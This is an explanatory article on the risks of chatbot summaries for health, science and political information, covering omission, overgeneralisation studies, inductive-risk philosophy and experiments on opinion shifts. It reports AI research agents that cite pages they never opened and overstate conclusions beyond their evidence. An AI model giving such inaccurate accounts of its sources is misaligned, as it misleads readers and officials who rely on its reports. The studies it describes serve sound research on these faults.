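# AI chatbots as sources for policy, medicine and public information: the risks of summaries on contested questions

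## What a summary leaves out, and why contested questions are different

A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a computer program that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue a given passage. Well-known chatbots include ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. People use them to draft letters, write code and look things up. When someone looks something up, the chatbot often replies with an AI summary, a shorter text that a language model writes from one or more sources. The paragraphs that now appear above many search results are also AI summaries.

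A question is contested when informed people disagree about the evidence, the values at stake, or both. Examples include whether a new drug is worth its side effects and whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. A summary of a contested question can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true, often because of what it leaves out.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that 49 per cent of US adults use chatbots and 42 per cent use them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, so more people read these summaries than use chatbots.

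People often ask chatbots about health. In May 2026 KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 29 per cent of adults used AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. Pew's figure is 20 per cent, but Pew asked about "medical advice", which is narrower. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says more than 200 million people a week ask it about health and wellness (The Spokesman-Review, *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*).

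Fewer people use chatbots for news and politics. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent of people across the countries it surveys use them for news each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025, and only 1 per cent call AI their main source. The growth is outside Britain and the United States, where Press Gazette, a trade publication, reports no rise. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8 per cent of US adults were asking chatbots for election information in mid-October, shortly before the midterms.

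### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers first train a model on text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word or part of a word. Further training pushes it towards answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. On its own, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, so many chatbots add a search step. Software turns the question into search queries, fetches web pages and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model then produces the answer one fragment at a time, each depending on the question, the passages and the answer so far. In The Telegraph India, Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, compared the result to an executive summary of the ten, twenty or thirty links a person would otherwise have to comb through.

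Material drops out at every step of this process. The search step determines which sources are considered at all, and outsiders know little about how it works. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, complains that AI companies do not disclose how their commercial models choose sources. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, political campaigns already write web content specifically so that chatbots will pick it up and repeat it.

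A summary also has to be selective about which claims it includes. Debates in the European Parliament are a good test of this because anyone can count who spoke. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that every model tested under-represented speakers from the middle of a debate when it summarised the debate in one go. Speakers' language and party also made a difference. The order of speaking is not a good reason to leave out an argument, and a reader of the summary would not know that this had happened.

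Qualifiers such as "in adults under 65", "over twelve weeks" and "compared with placebo" are also easy to lose, because they take up room and a sentence reads better without them. A summary that drops them overgeneralises, meaning it states a finding more broadly than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found overgeneralisation in most of the ten models they tested.

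Finally, a summary can change the framing of its source, meaning the emphasis, order and wording that favour one reading of the same facts. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the tone of interviews and product reviews (positive, neutral or negative) with the tone of their summaries. Most of the four models tested changed the tone about 15 per cent of the time, and one small model did so 34.5 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, and the rates are of historical interest, but every summary rewords its source and so can still shift the tone.

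Researchers usually grade summaries for faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports every statement in the summary. A grader can check this sentence by sentence. Omission means leaving out something in the source that would change what a reader concludes or does. It is harder to check because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, it leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. To detect it, they replace one fact in the source with another of the same type, such as one number with another, and measure how much this changes the probability that a model assigns to the original summary. The probability should change if the summary contains the fact. They tested the method on 80 matched pairs of summaries, in which one summary covered a fact and the other omitted it. After they allowed for the effect of harmless paraphrase, the method scored between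 0.591 and 0.624 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A deeper difficulty is deciding what belongs in a summary. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in summaries of hospital stays, assesses separately whether a sentence in the patient's record belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. To estimate what belongs, the system learns from clinicians' old summaries and predicts the probability that a clinician would have included the point. This is reasonable in a hospital, where clinicians broadly agree on what such a summary is for. On a contested question there is no such agreement to learn from. Two sides of a dispute over a drug may well disagree about whether a summary should name the trial's funder, for the same reasons that they disagree about the drug.

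### A poem, an address and a dispute

It helps to compare a summary of a disputed question with other things people ask chatbots for.

| | A poem | A polling-station address | A summary of a disputed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a right answer to check against? | No, and nobody needs one | Yes, the election office has it | For single statements, yes; for the balance between them, no |
| Can the reader notice a fault? | Yes, by reading the poem | Yes, by looking up the address, or else at a locked door | Rarely, short of reading the sources |
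| How much must the writer leave out? | Nothing in particular | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |
| What if many people get the same slant? | A lot of similar poems | Many people go to the wrong place, and the mistake soon comes to light | Many people lean the same way with no sign that anything is wrong |

Chatbots can also do serious harm on questions with a settled answer, such as an address. In one test that NPR describes, Claude gave registration deadlines for a congressional district in Michigan that were later than the real ones, and a voter who trusted them could have lost the chance to vote. Testers can find and count errors like this because the correct deadlines are published. On a disputed question, the harm to any one reader may be slight, but testers have nothing comparable to check the answer against.

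People seem to ask chatbots more contested questions than procedural ones. Pew Research Center found that, among Americans who used chatbots for election information in 2026, 76 per cent wanted to know where candidates stand and 71 per cent wanted to check things they had heard. Only 40 per cent asked about registration, polling places or postal voting, and 40 per cent wanted suggestions on how to vote. In the KFF poll, 69 per cent of those who use AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true information from false. Even if they can, that would not help them much with a summary that is entirely true but leaves out something important.

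### One trial, three summaries

Suppose a company pays for a trial of its new tablet for chronic back pain. (Both the trial and its numbers are fictional.) The investigators recruit 400 adults under 65 and give half of them the tablet and half a placebo for twelve weeks. Pain falls by at least half in 92 of the 200 people on the tablet, or 46 per cent, and in 68 of the 200 on placebo, or 34 per cent. Thirty people on the tablet have dizzy spells, against ten on placebo. Here are three summaries:

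- "In a randomised trial of 400 adults, people who took the tablet were 35 per cent more likely than those on placebo to see their back pain halve."
- "In a trial that the manufacturer paid for, most people who took the tablet did not see their pain halve, and dizzy spells were three times as common as on placebo."
- "A single twelve-week trial found a 12-point difference in pain relief. There is no evidence yet on longer use or on patients over 65."

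A patient who reads about the 35 per cent will probably ask for a prescription, but probably won't if they read about the manufacturer and the dizzy spells instead. An official deciding whether a health service should pay for the tablet could take the summary about the single trial as a reason to wait a year. All three summaries are faithful. The summaries that favour the tablet and favour waiting both omit the dizziness and the funder, while the one against it omits that people on placebo did worse.

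A better summary could easily say that, out of every hundred people who take the tablet for twelve weeks, about 12 more get substantial relief than would on placebo, and about 10 more get dizzy. A chatbot that always gave numbers in this form would be more useful than one that did not. But someone or something would still have to decide whether to mention the funder in the opening line, at the end or not at all, and whether dizziness matters more than the word suggests, as it would for a reader who drives a lorry.

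Giving each side equal room doesn't prevent slant either. Suppose a website asserts, with no data, that the tablet causes cancer. "Researchers report pain relief, while critics warn of cancer" would be accurate about who says what, but it would be false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as if they had equal standing. To avoid that, the writer has to judge how good the evidence is on each side, and judging badly also slants the summary.

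### How much evidence is enough

The shortest summary of the trial would be "the tablet works" or "nobody has shown that the tablet works", depending on the standard of evidence. If the tablet did nothing, a difference as large as the one in the trial would turn up by chance between 1 and 2 per cent of the time. Many researchers accept a result when that figure is below 5 per cent, so they would conclude that the tablet works, but in fields that ask for 1 per cent the case would be unproven.

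The choice between those standards is the subject of an old argument in the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner's example is a drug that may contain a toxic ingredient. Anyone would want a very high degree of confidence before accepting that the amount is not lethal, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Equally strong evidence could therefore justify accepting the claim about the buckles but not the one about the drug. Since the difference lies in how much harm a mistake would do, the scientist has made a value judgement.

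One objection is that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. Rudner replies that reporting a probability of, say, 98 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 98 per cent, which requires the same kind of decision. This seems logically right, but it matters less in practice than Rudner suggests, because a small mistake about a probability usually does less harm than a mistake about whether a drug works. A summariser who gives the figures without a verdict hands part of the decision back to the reader, but still chooses which figures to give.

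Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, addresses that remaining part. "Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's name for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and Douglas argues that scientists run it well before they reach a conclusion. The best evidence for this comes from three counts of rat liver tumours on the same microscope slides. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first in 1978, in a study of rats given dioxin, a pollutant, and regulators relied heavily on it. A pathologist did a recount for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a panel of seven did another in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three counts differed, and the panel members disagreed among themselves, so they settled doubtful cases by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers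 and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all malignant will make it look more dangerous, and industry may pay for needless regulation. After the 1990 recount, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rule.

Douglas gives values a role here only because scientists can be wrong and their errors can harm people. Values cannot count as evidence, since wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Another philosopher, Ernan McMullin, held that the people who apply the science should weigh the possible harms. Douglas answers that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, and that people who see only the final count cannot weigh the borderline slides.

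This last point applies almost unchanged to summaries. An official who reads "the tablet works" cannot weigh a dizzy spell that the summary left out. Philosophers still disagree about the inductive-risk argument. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, grant that a recent critic has refuted some versions of it, but maintain that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. A modest version is enough for summaries. Any flat assertion on uncertain evidence implies a threshold for how much evidence is enough, and the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

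This applies to chatbots even if they cannot make value-based judgements at all, as the medical researchers whose audit The Telegraph India describes wrote. When a chatbot writes "The tablet works", something has set the threshold for saying so, presumably some mixture of the training text, the raters' tastes and the company's instructions, none of which need have been produced with back pain or lorry drivers in mind. Rudner worried most about scientists who make such decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", a description that also fits a threshold nobody chose.

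### Illusions of understanding

Readers are less likely to correct for all this if they feel sure after reading a summary, and Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, give reasons to expect that they will. They use "illusion of understanding" to mean a mistaken belief about how well one understands something. Of the several kinds they describe, two bear directly on summaries. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand a matter more deeply than they do; someone who has read the "35 per cent more likely" sentence may well feel informed about the tablet. In the illusion of objectivity, people think that an AI tool has no standpoint, or can represent every standpoint, when it reflects the standpoints of its training data and its developers.

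The paper is about scientists, and one of the uses it examines is AI as an "Oracle" that reads and digests a scientific literature too large for any person. It makes an argument and does not measure how chatbot answers affect readers, but it draws on experiments in which people trusted AI more when tasks seemed objective and when their workload was heavy. A civil servant with forty studies to read before a deadline fits that description, so it is at least plausible that the argument applies beyond science.

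Messeri and Crockett also hold that better models will not remove these illusions. This is convincing for the illusion of objectivity, because a more fluent and accurate answer looks even more like a view from nowhere. It is less convincing for the illusion of depth, because a chatbot could begin with what it had left out and why that might matter, and some readers would take that into account.

### Human summarisers do the same

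Journalists, civil servants and the writers of medical reviews also leave things out every day. Peters and Chin-Yee cite several studies in which scientists and science reporters overstated findings. Rudner and Douglas were writing about people, who had illusions of understanding long before chatbots existed. So neither argument, taken alone, is a reason to prefer a human summary to a machine's. Anyone who criticises a chatbot's summary as selective should say what it is more selective than.

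Chatbot summaries may differ from human ones in how their slants add up over many readers. A summary's slant is the sum of two parts, one shared by all summaries of the subject and one peculiar to the writer. If a thousand people read summaries by a thousand independent writers, the shared part remains, but the peculiar parts mostly cancel. Their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of writers, so for a thousand writers it is about a thirtieth of the typical size for one. If all thousand people instead get their summaries from one model, that model's peculiar slant does not cancel and passes in full into what the public believes. This concern is more than theoretical, because experiments have measured shifts in opinion among people who read accurate summaries.

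Human writers also share slants, as when a hundred newspapers rewrite one press release, so the question is how much more chatbots share them. The market is concentrated. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 per cent of US adults use ChatGPT, with Gemini next at 24 per cent. Switching to a rival product may not help, because every model in the European Parliament test neglected the speakers in the middle. Messeri and Crockett call the result in science a "monoculture", in which one approach crowds out the others, along with the people who would have noticed its mistakes.

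However, chatbots do not give everyone the same answer. Batista told NPR that a chatbot might select things that reinforce a user's existing leaning, so that people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." If this is common, each person would move further in their own direction instead of the whole audience drifting the same way, and a tester who averaged all the answers could find no slant.

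But uniformity also makes faults easier to correct, because a developer who finds one in a model can fix it for every user at once, which nobody can do for a thousand reporters. In the European Parliament study, a more structured way of summarising largely fixed all the models' neglect of speakers in the middle of a debate. But the researchers noticed the fault only because they could compare the summary with the whole debate, and readers seldom make that comparison. The Reuters Institute found that, across 27 countries and territories, 9 per cent of people use chatbots for news and 4 per cent of people always or often click through to the original story. Those who do are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify what they have read.

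## Summaries of scientific papers that overstate the findings

Overgeneralisation is easier to measure than most faults in a summary. A scientific paper usually contains a sentence or two stating its findings, so a researcher can check whether the chatbot's summary claims more. Peters and Chin-Yee, a philosopher and a medical researcher, did this for 4,900 summaries from ten models. Four of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2, were in wide use when the study began in January 2024. The researchers added six newer models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, in March 2025, but all ten now have successors.

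Most of the summaries (4,300) were of abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts, as of December 2023, from each of eight leading journals. Four of the journals were medical (the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*) and four covered science or psychology more broadly, including *Nature* and *Science*. The remaining 600 summaries were of 100 full articles on clinical studies. *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that experts write for doctors, had already summarised all of these articles, so the researchers could compare the chatbots' summaries with human ones as well as with the originals.

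### Three ways to broaden a claim

The study counts three kinds of change.

- **A quantified result becomes a generic claim.** A generic is a statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or "46 per cent" attached, such as "children like sweets". One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks had gone, and the conclusion had said nothing about safety.
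- **The past tense becomes the present.** In a trial of caffeinated coffee, drinking it "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- **A description becomes a recommendation.** The authors of a study on the design of official messages wrote that their findings had "immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2's summary was that communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs".

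Two experts read each text and marked it as generalised if any claim about results was generic, in the present tense or a recommendation, and as restricted otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is high for judgements about language.

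The researchers also varied the prompt, the instruction given to the model with the text. In the first, they only asked for a summary. In the second, they told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. In the third, they told it not to introduce inaccuracies. Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already made a generalised claim. For each model that received all three prompts, the table shows how many of its summaries of the same 100 abstracts were generalised.

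| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The headline figure of 26 to 73 per cent overgeneralisation for the three worst models comes from subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already general from these counts. DeepSeek's 46 becomes 26, and LLaMA's 93 becomes 73. If anything, this understates the problem, because only the other 80 abstracts could be overgeneralised. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of those 80 when the prompt asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of them with a plain request, and narrowed only three of the 20 general ones.

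The Claude models did best. Claude 2 wrote 19 generalised summaries, one fewer than the abstracts contained. But Peters and Chin-Yee divided the models too sharply into six that overgeneralise and four that do not. They put ChatGPT-4.5, which wrote 41 generalised summaries, in the first group and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote 40, in the second. The p-values (the chance of a difference at least that large if the model had no such tendency) were 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5 and 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05. Under the stricter cut-off of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee had set for this analysis, ChatGPT-4.5 would also be in the second group.

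Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company. With the plain request, Claude's count rose from 19 to 31 to 40 over three versions, and LLaMA's rose from 51 to 89. OpenAI's rose from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5.

### Coefficients, odds and "five times as likely"

The study's other well-known figures come from logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the other factors stay the same. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or *p*/(1 − *p*). If half of a model's summaries are generalised, the odds are 1, and if four in five are, the odds are 4. The regression fits an equation of the form

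ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* stands for a factor such as the prompt or the model, and each *b* is its coefficient. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, adding *b* to it multiplies the odds by e to the power *b*. This multiplier is the odds ratio.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that some models generalised less at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At 0 the model always picks the most probable word, while at 0.7 it sometimes picks a less probable one. The coefficient for moving from 0.7 to 0 was −1.432, and e^−1.432 is about 0.24, so the odds of a generalised summary fell by 76 per cent. The paper describes such summaries as "76% less likely", which most readers will take to be about probability. For a model that generalises in half of its summaries, the odds would fall from 1 to 0.24,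 and the probability from 50 per cent to 0.24/1.24, or 19 per cent, which is still a large drop. The standard error of 0.37 gives a 95 per cent range for the odds ratio of roughly 0.12 to 0.50, so the lower temperature clearly reduced generalisation in those models, though the size of the reduction is uncertain.

The human summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the chatbots' summaries as in the human ones, but this does not mean that nearly five times as many were general. If a third of the human summaries were general, for instance, 71 per cent of the chatbots' would be, about twice the share. The figure also averages over very different models. GPT-4 Turbo's odds were about twice those of the human writers, and DeepSeek's were about 29 times as high. The researchers did not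 run Claude on the full articles.

*Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison because experts write it for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers have more reason to exaggerate, and the press release about their own study supports their point. Utrecht University's release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, says that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 per cent of cases. That figure comes from one model with one prompt, and the researchers checked only whether conclusions were broader than the source, not whether they were wrong.

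### Why asking for accuracy may have backfired

Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised summary compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95 per cent range 1.11 to 3.26), though the true effect could be anything from slight to a tripling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its count of generalised summaries fell from 31 to 24. Chin-Yee and Peters are especially worried about this result because a student or an official who asks for an accurate summary will probably trust the answer more.

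The researchers tentatively suggest an explanation from psychology. People who try not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, and an instruction that mentions inaccuracies might similarly make inaccuracies more likely. This is more of an analogy than an explanation, and it would need testing with other wordings, since the study used only one sentence to ask for accuracy and the fault could lie in that sentence. A model may also associate "inaccuracies" with wrong numbers and invented facts, and not with changes of tense, so it would have no reason to keep the past tense. That would explain why the prompt failed to help, though not why it made the summaries worse.

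Peters and Chin-Yee hypothesise that models learn to overgeneralise from the human raters whose preferences guide training. Raters may favour answers that sound confident and apply to everybody over answers full of doses, durations and age limits, which are harder to read. If so, training teaches models to drop the details that limit a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee reasoned that a model still in development should then overgeneralise less than a finished one. ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released as a "research preview", did overgeneralise less, but one model is weak evidence. The low counts for Claude also suggest that even if raters do encourage overgeneralisation, developers can counteract it.

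Some support comes from *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers and three colleagues. They asked people and two models how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people, 64 per cent chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6 per cent chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version 52 per cent of the time, often on the grounds that it was confident, direct and easiest for non-experts to use, which are the qualities that raters supposedly reward. However, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose much as people did, with 56 per cent for "This study suggests". A model's stated reasons are also weak evidence about how its training shaped it.

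### How much of the result is grammar

The weakest part of the 2025 study is its treatment of tense. The researchers define every generic as being in the present tense, and recommendations nearly always are too. A summary that reports results in the present tense therefore always counts as generalised, and one in the past tense hardly can. For the four older models, at least, the study was in effect counting changes of tense. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that moved from past to present equals the total number that overgeneralised. Both numbers are 41 for GPT-4 Turbo with the plain request, for example, and 10 for Claude 2.

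The finding is mostly about how models summarise cautious medical prose. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already made a generalised claim. Medical journals tend to prefer the past tense, and only 20 of their abstracts made one. In GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, the count rose from 20 to 50 for the medical abstracts but only from 88 to 91 for the others. GPT-3.5 Turbo's whole increase came from the medical abstracts.

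A change of tense can be harmless or serious. Few readers would draw a different lesson from "coffee does not increase premature heartbeats" than from "coffee did not". But another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". This presents a correlation as a cause, which might lead a doctor to promise a patient a benefit that the study did not show. The researchers classify both examples as changes of tense. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Patricia Thaine, co-founder of the company Private AI, suggested that future studies test which types of claim are most prone to overgeneralisation. It would be just as useful to know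 which changes matter.

In the follow-up study, Peters and colleagues showed 432 people, 240 of them with graduate or professional degrees, 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Some participants saw each conclusion as a generic, others saw it in the past tense, and others saw it with a hedge such as "might". They rated how widely the finding applied on a five-point scale, from only the people in the study to all people. The past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points on average and hedging by 0.30, so tense has a modest effect on how broad a claim seems. The drop was about half a point larger among psychologists than among laypeople. A past-tense summary may therefore help the general public, whom one might most want to protect, less than it helps experts.

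The study also had ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rate the conclusions, 50 times each. Both models rated generics as broader than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them as broader than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5 also rated generics a full point more credible than laypeople did. Peters and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why models write so many generics, because the ratings indicate that models associate the generic form with wider scope and stronger evidence. This is plausible, but the study did not test whether the models that gave high ratings also wrote broad summaries.

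People rated past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points, and hedged claims less credible, by 0.14 points. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, and the ratings suggest that readers would not trust those summaries any less.

### Whether the original is the right yardstick

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch makes a broader criticism of the study. Abstracts are among the most guarded parts of a paper, and authors go well beyond them in their discussion sections. Readers want a summary to explain what a result means, which involves some generalising. On this view, the study measures how far a summary departs from the source's wording, but not whether the departure is a reasonable inference or an exaggeration.

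Peters and Chin-Yee concede much of this. They say that a generic claim is fine when the evidence supports it, and that they did not check whether it did. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the authors' claim and not a larger one. That seems right for the dulaglutide summary, because a reader who saw "effective and safe" could not know that the conclusion did not mention safety. It is less convincing for another of their examples, an abstract reporting that patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3's summary was that the study "suggests" enoxaparin is more effective at preventing clots, which is the conclusion a surgeon would draw.

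Comparing summaries with abstracts can also be too lenient a test. A summary that copied an exaggerated abstract word for word would get a perfect score under Peters and Chin-Yee's method. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers overstate their own results, and they present a system that finds the evidence for each claim in the body of the paper and scores how far the claim exceeds it. They developed it on more than 10,000 sets of claims and evidence from two machine-learning conferences. A version for clinical trials would test medical summaries better than any comparison with abstracts, and would also detect exaggeration by the papers' own authors.

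Rates of overstatement measured in medicine may not hold in other fields. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that the strength of authors' claims differs greatly between fields, and that claims are weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. A model that strengthens every claim by the same amount would distort a careful sociology paper more than it would distort a theorem.

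### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the original test on 2026 models with the same abstracts and coding. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same faults, but used only one paper, Peters and Chin-Yee's own. Larger studies still find closely related faults in recent models.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied certainty instead of scope. They had models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain, without being told which was which. It compared each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the text that came first. On 240 pairs that 129 people also judged, the model's judgments matched the average human judgment more closely than a typical individual's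 did.

Models asked to rewrite a scientific finding as newspaper copy changed its level of certainty in 44 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Real news reports of the same findings changed it in 24 per cent, but the comparison is rough because journalists had other material to draw on. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. Among the larger models, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 per cent of the findings and GPT-5.4 of 46 per cent, although GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. When models worked on whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of fewer claims, 15 to 25 per cent, but raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues have not checked their measure for abstracts against human judgement as thoroughly as the one for single sentences.

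When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased a radiology sentence, it had raised the certainty in 20 per cent of cases after one round and in 40 per cent after five. This could matter because a chatbot may well summarise a web page that another chatbot wrote from a third chatbot's output.

These results conflict with some of the practical advice from 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended a temperature of 0, but in the tests by Belem and colleagues that setting increased distortion in every model, mostly by raising certainty further. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both results may be correct. Still, changing the temperature is not a reliable remedy, and few users of ordinary chatbots can do it anyway.

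This time, asking the models for care helped. Belem and colleagues told them to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same degree of certainty. With all three instructions, the models still altered the certainty in 42 per cent of news rewrites, down from 64 per cent, but they overstated it about as often as they understated it. Only the instruction about certainty removed the lean towards overconfidence.

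Chatbots also overstate findings on a larger scale, in long research reports for which they search the web and read many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that write such reports. For each main conclusion in a report, one program collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (a fair statement of the evidence) to 5, with 3 or more meaning that the claim was materially overstated. One recurring pattern, which the paper calls "scope expansion", was to present a result from one setting as a general truth, much as in the 2025 study.

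On the largest set of questions, 27 per cent of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, against 51 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because a human annotator agreed with only 62 per cent of the flags they checked. But the order of the companies is the reverse of what Peters and Chin-Yee found, when Claude was the safest choice. Their advice to use Claude for summarising science no longer holds, at least for reports of this kind, and similar advice given today could become outdated just as quickly.

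*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 200 individual clinical trials, with separate versions for doctors, patients and payers. The main fault in all three models was making claims that the trial record did not support. A system that supplied extra material from a medical database improved an automated faithfulness score by 0.013, too little for a reader to notice.

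Singha Roy and colleagues had more success, partly because they found a simple cause. The systems they tested seldom read what they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family as Sol, opened 19 per cent of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. For the rest, they relied on the extracts that the search tool returned, so qualifiers deep in a paper were unlikely to reach the report. The researchers then gave both models the full documents and told them to match each claim to the strength of its evidence. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. Either measure alone had a much smaller effect. The reports often kept the same main conclusions but stated their limits, and they grew by about a third.

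## Accurate summaries that shift readers' opinions

A researcher can catch an overstated finding by comparing the summary with the paper, but slant is harder to catch this way because two faithful summaries can still leave readers with different opinions. A more direct test is to give people different summaries and ask what they think afterwards. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,912 people in the United States and two episodes from US history in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*.

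One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was the 1968 protest campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups that called for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. The protests led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Neither event is widely known, so most participants probably relied on what the researchers gave them.

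The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the summaries of both events. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged the scores over the two events.

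| Version | How the researchers made it | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Trimmed the articles to the length of the AI summaries | 3.47 | – | – |
| Default | Told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that it was a historian and teacher | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal framing | Gave GPT-4o a set of liberal answers to an opinion survey first | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
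| Conservative framing | Gave it conservative answers to the same survey | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A *d* of 0.14 is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The figure for the liberal framing is 58 per cent.

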